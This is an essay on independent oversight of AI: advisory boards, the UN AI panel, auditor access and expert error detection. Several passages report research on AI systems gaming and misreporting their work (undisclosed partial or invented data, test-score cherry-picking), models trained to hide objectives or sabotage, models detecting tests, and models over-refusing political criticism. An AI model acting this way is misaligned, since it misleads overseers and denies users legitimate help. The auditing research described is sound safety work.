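A company that sets its board's agenda can leave out the most important decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes and loosen rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Oversight Board's co-chair said the changes came as a surprise. Nobody had asked the Board whether the rules should change, though it could still rule on individual posts under the new ones.

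Letting a board choose its own subjects doesn't solve this problem. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of how ten AI models, including one of Meta's, handle requests for political criticism. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech, and often cited local laws as a reason to refuse, even though the researchers asked from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Meta had no role in the research, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested. AGMAI had a similar experience when it advised OpenAI on a subject outside its remit.

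The company must therefore also have a duty to consult the board before making certain decisions. For the example encyclopedia, these might include replacing the underlying model or adding entries on doses for children. The list has to exist before the decisions come up, because a company in a hurry will find reasons why a change doesn't count.

### What members must keep secret

Some secrecy is reasonable, because members may see patient data, details of an unreleased model, or an unfixed security flaw. But if the company can decide afterwards what was confidential, it can apply that label to anything that embarrasses it.

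Complete secrecy also makes a board useless as evidence. The decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not public. An essay on Just Security criticizes the committee for not preventing the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee objected and was overruled, approved the features, or never discussed them. Yoshino and Lemos make a related complaint about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors. They admire the idea but object that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it.

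A sensible confidentiality agreement would list in advance the kinds of information that members must protect, and for how long. It would also let the board say publicly that it asked for something and didn't get it, since this reveals no secret and helps readers judge how far to trust the board's approval.

### Whether the company must answer in public

A company that doesn't have to reply to advice can ignore it without consequence. Meta has to reply to its Oversight Board, and had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its recommendations "either whole or in part" (Yoshino and Lemos). Social Media Today reports that Meta implemented 75%, which sounds better because it omits "in part".

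Even the careful version of this figure is hard to interpret, because it doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones or show which ones Meta would have made anyway. A board could also raise the figure by asking for less. Some changes were clearly real. After advice from the Board, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts following a government report, and Turner says notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. Other changes had mixed results. The Board criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media as confusing, and the company replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info". Thubron reports in *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* that people then complained that the new label was vague or easy to miss.

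An adoption rate covers only the questions that reached the board, so it can stay high while the company makes its biggest decisions alone. Meta's January 2025 decision need not have lowered the rate, because Meta made it before the Board could recommend anything.

A public list of recommendations would be more informative than a percentage. Each item could include the company's response, the date by which it promised to act, and evidence that it did.

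### Whether any decision binds the company

Unlike an ordinary advisory board, the Oversight Board can make binding decisions. It has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta must comply when the board orders it to restore or remove a post. The board's policy advice is not binding. A company whose board only gives advice can accept the suggestions that are easy to carry out, reject the difficult ones, and still claim to listen to its board.

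Something similar could work for an AI knowledge system. The board of the example encyclopedia might have the power to take down an entry it considers dangerous until someone corrects it, while the company makes every other decision. This power would be modest, since the board reads only a tiny part of the encyclopedia.

Binding powers also have drawbacks. If the board takes down a correct entry that a doctor needs that evening, the board is responsible for the result, so members may want legal protection and more time for each entry. The company also has more reason to pack a powerful board with friends, so members who make binding decisions should have secure appointments.

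### A small charter as a worked example

MESA is a research-computing project whose plans include AI agents. A reviewer of its funding proposal to the US National Science Foundation recommended an outside ethics board. The MESA project's *AI Ethics Advisory Board* sets out the board's terms on a single page.

| Rule | What the charter provides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Three or four outside experts, drawn from early users and community partners. It has no rule on removal | Members know the system, but some may rely on it for their own work |
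| Payment | Annual fees and travel costs for the two years of the award | Members know what they will get, but the money ends with the award |
| Agenda | Data policy, the safety of AI agents, who gets access, and plans for future funding | Broad, and it includes a subject on which the project's interests and the public's may differ |
| Secrecy | The project's operations manager writes the minutes. A public summary doesn't attribute views to members | Members can speak frankly, but a member of staff controls the record |
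| Public reply | The project records its reasons for adopting or rejecting advice in the minutes | The public may see the advice but not the reasons for refusing it |
| Binding decisions | None. The lead researcher and a change control board decide | The project can refuse any advice |

This is a decent charter for a small project, and more than many companies publish, but it has some flaws. It says that the board "governs" the project, although the board only advises. One passage provides for two meetings a year, and another for one in person and about three online. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the disclosures go into the minutes of the change control board, and the charter doesn't commit the project to publishing them.

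Three small, easy changes would make the board noticeably more independent. Members could approve the minutes before they become final, the public summary could include the project's reasons, and the charter could say who may remove a member and on what grounds.

### Are company-created boards worth having?

Yoshino and Lemos argue that companies should create boards because by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. A board can respond faster, and if it publishes its reasons, others can criticise them and later decisions can build on them. It should also judge the company by standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law.

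Suzanne Nossel, also a member of the Board, called her essay on the subject *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens so that he couldn't act on a temptation he knew was coming. A company that gives a board secure funding and real powers similarly commits itself while behaving well is still easy. Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models because, as Yoshino and Lemos report, it has no enforcement mechanism. On this view, a company's published values are worth little until somebody outside can hold the company to them.

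The three have experience that few others have, but they also have a stake in the answer. The Oversight Board would like to work for AI companies, though no company had publicly taken up the idea by July 2026. In October, the Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers.

Critics think such boards give a company credibility without taking away any of its power. After Meta changed its content moderation in January 2025, a coalition of more than 250 civil society organisations, researchers and campaigners called on the members of its Oversight Board to resign together. They wrote that the Board had "no real power" and that its members were helping to hide this by staying. Another group of long-standing critics said that if the Board had no role in the biggest change to content moderation since its founding,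 the experiment had failed. The Board replied that it would examine how the changes affected its cases, issue binding decisions, and make recommendations that Meta would have to answer.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would happen without the Board. If Meta would otherwise face stricter laws, the Board may be doing harm by making those laws look unnecessary. If the alternative is no outside scrutiny, then 200 binding decisions and some better notices to users are worth having. Nobody has good evidence on which alternative is more likely. In the United States, at least, there was little sign of strict laws on content moderation in 2025, which favours keeping the Board.

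The critics are more convincing about boards with weaker terms. Meta's Board can publish, gets public answers and can overrule the company on individual posts, yet it had no say in the most important decision of its lifetime. An advisory board with none of these powers is closer to a group of consultants. Its members may give excellent advice and prevent mistakes, but listing them on a website shouldn't make anyone trust the product more.

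The essay on Just Security proposes spreading the work among independent boards, civil society groups, academic labs and councils of users. A company then couldn't silence all of them by closing one. They would still need access to the systems, which in most cases only the company or the law can give them.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

Keeping a company from choosing a board's members doesn't remove every conflict of interest, as the United Nations has found. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess, for governments, the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the experts and the member states appointed them, with no AI company having a vote.

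Even so, some of the members work for AI companies. The Slovak news agency SITA's report on the nominations, *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, lists one from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by a former negotiator for developing countries, four of the forty members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. Governments had broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of such firms, but they couldn't agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its procedures.

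The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money originally came from the technology sector. It gave no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers can't check. They also note that the panel warned against relying on safety tests that developers run on their own systems, then drew heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about AI's capabilities. Even a panel with no financial ties would have this problem, because the companies produce much of the data.

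When the panel's members were nominated, the UN said they would serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Guterres called the panel "fully independent", but McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that this claim needs further support. In September, the news site Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. It was sensible to concede this, because a member who serves in a personal capacity doesn't speak for an employer but still receives a salary from one. A conflict of interest describes a person's situation, and it can exist even if the person's judgement is sound.

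Tucker and colleagues compare how three scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a public, searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication and a committee that can tell members to stay out of particular discussions. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money goes to a particular piece of work.

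A panel on AI or a company's advisory board would lose people who know how the systems work if it excluded everyone with ties to industry, though that rule would be simpler. A cardiologist who once consulted for the makers of the example encyclopedia might be the best reviewer of its entries on heart disease, as long as readers know about the consulting and someone else reviews the entries she helped design.

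## Can outside reviewers examine a model's assumptions?

Outside reviewers can examine some of a model's assumptions, and how many depends largely on what the company lets them see. They can read the documented ones and challenge them. They can find others by testing the model, if someone thinks of the right test. Assumptions hidden in learned parameters are the hardest to find, and investigators often miss them even when they can look inside the model.

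### Why a conventional model is easier to challenge

Doctors use the Cockcroft–Gault equation to estimate how quickly a patient's kidneys clear waste, in millilitres a minute, before they choose a dose:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Weight is in kilograms, and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, is in milligrams per decilitre. A reviewer can object to any part of this equation and work out how much the objection matters. For a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0, the estimate is 42.5. Without the 0.85, it would be 50. If a drug needs a lower dose below 45, she would get the lower dose only with the 0.85 included.

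Reviewers can also examine more complicated analyses this way, by running every reasonable version. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents analyse brain scans and record each choice they make. In one study of 363 people, half of them with schizophrenia, the agents ran 480 versions of the analysis. One hypothesis was that patients would differ from other people more in the connections between groups of brain regions than in those within a group. It held in all 12 comparisons that used either of two simple correlation measures and in none of the 12 that used the other two measures of connection. The finding therefore depended on the choice of measure, which many readers of a finished paper would overlook.

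The same study shows why somebody has to read the code. After a server fault, an agent counted every statistically significant difference as support for the hypothesis, including differences in the wrong direction, so the hypothesis seemed to hold almost everywhere. The system's automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and outputs.

A language model also consists of equations, but reading them doesn't help much because they have the same form whatever the model has learned. What it has learned about kidneys is spread across billions of parameters, none of which is labelled "age" or "sex". The kidney equation's adjustment for women is a single number, 0.85, which a reviewer can challenge directly, but a reviewer who disagrees with how a language model treats women can't find one number that is responsible.

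### Four assumptions in the example encyclopedia

Suppose the nine experts want to know why an entry in the example encyclopedia recommends one drug over another. Any of four assumptions could explain it.

| Assumption | What would reveal it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources to trust | The list of approved sources, and search logs that show what the system retrieved | The company. Readers see only the citations |
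| How to weigh conflicting trials | The written instructions, and tests with invented trials | The company has the instructions. Anyone who can feed documents to the system can run the tests |
| The cut-off date, after which the system knows nothing new | The dates of the training data and the sources, and questions about recent events | The company has the dates. Anyone who can query the system can ask the questions |
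| What training rewarded | The instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, their ratings, and the training records | Whoever trained the model, which may be a supplier and not the encyclopedia's maker |

An assumption can be partly documented and partly hidden. For example, the company might instruct the system to give large trials more weight, and the model might also have learned to favour famous journals.

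The experts could test for unstated assumptions by writing summaries of two invented trials of the same drug, one with 4,000 patients that found no benefit and one with 200 that found a large benefit. They would ask the system for an entry based on both, then change one detail at a time, such as the order of the summaries, the journal or the funder. They would need to repeat each version because a model's answers vary by chance. If the conclusion usually flips when the small trial comes first, the experts have found an assumption that nobody wrote down. The test would not show the effect of details they hadn't thought to change.

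A system that searches for documents has at least two cut-off dates, one for the model's training and one for its collection of sources. The training data may also contain little about the last few months before the model's official cut-off, because people hadn't yet written much about them. To test how current the system is, the experts could pick a dozen drugs that regulators withdrew on known dates and see which withdrawals the entries mention.

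The experts would find it much harder to establish what training rewarded. After the initial training, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. They often build a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and adjust the main model to score well with it. If the raters liked confident answers, the encyclopedia may leave out doubts that a careful doctor would mention. The experts could notice the missing doubts, but they would need the ratings to find out whether training was the cause. Even the company might not know, since raters can share a preference that isn't in their instructions.

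### What each level of access adds

Reviewers with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks through the kind of connection that software developers use. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

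Reviewers can detect an assumption from a model's outputs, but they can rarely tell where it came from. If the encyclopedia always follows American guidelines, the cause could be an instruction, the list of sources or the training data, and the company would have to fix each one differently. Process records can help narrow down the cause. They can also show where an idea came from, which was the open question in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

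Training data shows what a model could have learned. Reviewers could search it for a retracted trial whose result appears in an entry, or count the documents that discuss doses for children. But finding the trial wouldn't prove that the entry relied on it.

Reviewers with the deepest access can study the model's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that reviewers who can work with a model's internals can run stronger attacks on it and interpret it better, and that code, documents and training data help them target their tests.

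Reviewers can learn a lot from a company's documents and staff without access to the model itself. Anthropic gave METR, for review, the unredacted version of a 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage its work, along with a draft internal critique of the report. METR also asked key employees questions. A reviewer with this sort of access can challenge a documented assumption directly. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

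Interviews can also reveal decisions that nobody recorded. Kim and colleagues wrote questions for everyone involved with a system, from its leaders and developers to the people it affects. For the encyclopedia, the board might learn more from an hour with whoever chose the sources than from another 30 entries.

### How much logs and code help

The best evidence on process records comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which studied two AI systems that carry out research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and a version of the AI Scientist. The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers then looked for four faults.

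**Choosing unsuitable datasets.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose difficulty the researchers had concealed. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose evenly until the researchers told it the best score so far on each dataset, after which 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, up from 18%.

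To test whether either system trained on the test data, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a legitimate method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But the AI Scientist scored above that limit in five of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, because it had used only part of the data or made up its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

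The systems could report either or both of two equally good measures of accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that either system picked the more flattering one. However, the order of the measures in the instructions affected what Agent Laboratory reported. When one measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both.

Researchers should use test data only once, at the end, because choosing among many attempts by test score makes the winner look better than it is. Luo and colleagues offered each AI research system five of its own studies and swapped the test scores so that the weakest study had the best one. After the swap, The AI Scientist picked the weakest study 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

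Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could catch these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave an AI classifier either each project's paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
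| Training on the test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking the study with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The classifier did no better than chance when it had only the paper. The same is plausible for human readers, who can't count failed attempts that a paper leaves out, but the experiment tested only the classifier. The classifier also knew which fault to look for, and the researchers had planted some faults by hand, altering the code and then the logs to match. A real fault might leave fainter traces, or none if the system never logged the step.

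Even with the logs and code, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, while catching 78% of the faulty ones. If ten projects in 100 were faulty, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 sound ones, and a person would have to check all 35 or so.

Some papers have faults that can be found only by checking the code. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the methods described in 75 AI-written papers with the code behind them. For four existing systems, the share of papers whose description matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%. For the researchers' own system, 14 out of 15 papers matched. The researchers work at Google, designed both the audit and the top-ranked system, and used AI models to make the comparisons, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Even so, the mismatches in the other systems' papers are reason enough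 to ask for the code.

For the encyclopedia, the equivalent records are the searches, the passages retrieved, the instructions and any earlier drafts. Reviewers could use them to check whether the system had read a trial before citing it, but not to find out what the model had learned in training.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers sometimes train a model to hide something and ask others to find it, to test whether reviewers can discover what a model has learned. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. For instance, the model would put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, or end an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries.

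Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports that the three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

This supports the case for deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The same people can't play the game again, because they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later post about automating such searches, adds that auditors vary in skill and that there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results.

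Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, and trained it to resist questioning. Simple black-box methods then failed almost completely. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active whenever the model applied one of the biases, but it also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure it would have led a team to the secret.

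*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave less encouraging results for tools that look inside models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including some that would be disastrous in a reference work, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring one country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

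The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This method needs only black-box access, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but none did as well as the best black-box tools. One activation tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

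These results don't show that reviewers can do without access to a model's internals. The investigator was a fairly small AI model that often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, and experienced people might do better. But access to a model's parameters is of little use to a board with nobody who can analyse them. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and reviewers of a real model can't know in advance how hard their case is. The best tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but was far less useful on models that had learned it from example conversations.

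People can find problems that automated reports miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and an Anthropic researcher given two hours to judge the five models classified them all correctly. The automated reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the clear evidence in a few. He found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

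This was an easy case because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the auditor was an insider who does similar work for real releases. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

### Why companies limit access

Companies give three main reasons for refusing access. Some information would help criminals or hostile governments misuse or steal a model. Some is commercially valuable, such as training methods and the amount of computing power used. Some belongs to other people, such as customers' conversations.

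Privacy is the easiest concern to address, because a company can often remove names or let reviewers work with a sample. Trade secrets are harder. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company sees as its most valuable property may be exactly what a reviewer needs to judge a risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

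These rules have drawbacks. Few people can do this work, and a ban on working for two companies at once leaves even fewer available. Employees may also speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights when it hadn't worked with an evaluator before. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve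 the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

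METR got better terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it can be disclosed after internal approval if the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's other staff can't see the team's work.

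Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and the same access as an employee. It can publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

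OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to evaluators. That fear would make interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals. According to METR, OpenAI did let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities.

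METR had deep access for a separate project, which it and Anthropic had begun planning before the September promises. From August to October, METR used interviews and data on unreleased models to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

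METR was still free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument when the secret is how to build more powerful AI faster, but it would be a poor reason for the makers of the example encyclopedia to hide which journals their system uses or how it weighs conflicting trials.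 A competitor might copy the method, but doctors need to know it before they rely on the entries.

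## How many errors do experts find when they read AI output?

Reviewers can miss errors even when they get all the access they ask for. When researchers planted serious errors in medical papers, journal reviewers found only a quarter to a third of them. There is less evidence on AI output, because most studies measure the quality of the output, not how many errors experts notice when they read it. But the existing evidence gives little reason to think AI-written text is easier to check.

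### Papers with planted errors

Researchers need a text with known errors to measure what reviewers miss. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

Godlee and colleagues mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change helped. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and their results didn't differ significantly from the others', so the low scores probably reflect ordinary reviewing.

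*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and 418 to 522 reviewers read each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

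The researchers in the trial also randomly assigned reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained one, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Trained reviewers spent no longer on each paper but were more likely to recommend rejecting it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring or feedback and finds no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the results varied a lot between trials. If a board meets every quarter and trains members only when they join, the benefit will probably be gone by the third meeting.

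Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, but reviewers don't seem to do better with natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

If the experts who read the example encyclopedia do about as well as the *BMJ*'s reviewers, they will find roughly 30 of every 100 serious errors in the entries they read, and the board has to account for the 70 they miss when it states an error rate. Two readers who each find 30% would together find 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if their chances of noticing an error were independent. The real gain from a second reader is probably smaller, because an error that one expert misses is often hard for another to notice too.

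### What experts made of AI research

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a question, runs for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The scientists couldn't see the code or the papers Kosmos had cited, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

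| Type of statement | Supported | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was least accurate when it interpreted its results. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true share of accurate ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

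An average Kosmos report describes three or four discoveries and makes about 25 claims about each. At 79.4% accuracy, 15 to 20 of those claims would be false. If interpretations are the weakest part, the false claims will be concentrated in the conclusions, the part most readers remember.

These figures estimate how many errors the reports contain, not how many an expert would catch by reading one. They may also slightly understate the errors. The scientists could at first answer "unsure". Where a statement was badly worded or lacked information, the researchers gave them a clarification that ordinary readers wouldn't have, then asked for a definite verdict.

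In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. They asked researchers who had written each paper, and so knew its subject unusually well, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

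The reviewers rejected both AI papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rated their certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5. In one paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who had worked on the same question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the other, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it tested.

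Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would be. Two papers is also a very small sample. But the faults the reviewers describe are still serious, and some would be hard to spot for a reader who didn't know what else the agent could have tried.

Reviewers like these are hard to find. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because, they say, such grading takes days of work by experts on the exact question. The example encyclopedia's nine experts will rarely have done research on the subject of the entry they review.

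### How often experts agree

The errors a board finds also depend on which expert reads the output. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same subset of submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms, some written by human reviewers and the rest by AI models. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

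Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. High agreement is expected here because most of the criticisms were correct, and two people who approve of nearly everything will usually agree. The published figures imply that both scientists called 743 of the criticisms correct. At least one scientist rejected each of the other 165, but both rejected only about 36 of them and they split on about 129.

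Statistics that adjust for chance agreement differ too much to settle how worrying this is. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is 0.28, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement on either measure. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. That is a fair reason, but a board mostly cares about the less common answer. The encyclopedia's board could agree on 86% of claims and still disagree about most of the errors.

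The scientists agreed even less about how important the criticisms were. They rated criticisms as significant, marginal or not significant, and gave the same rating 59.9% of the time. A medical board would need a more concrete question, such as whether an error could change what a doctor prescribes.

*From Data to Insights* (Cichewicz, 2026) describes a test of summaries that an AI tool wrote for three reviews of cancer research. The summaries scored 4.9 out of 5 for citation accuracy, 4.3 for writing, 3.6 for faithfulness to the sources, 3.4 for completeness and 2.7 for handling nuance and uncertainty. The test found no invented citations, though some claims left out relevant evidence. The abstract doesn't give the number of raters or how often they agreed, so it's unclear whether another expert would also have given nuance the lowest score.

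The pattern is still plausible, and it makes reviewing harder. A summary with accurate citations and good prose looks trustworthy, but its main faults are things it leaves out or states too firmly.

### When the answer key is wrong

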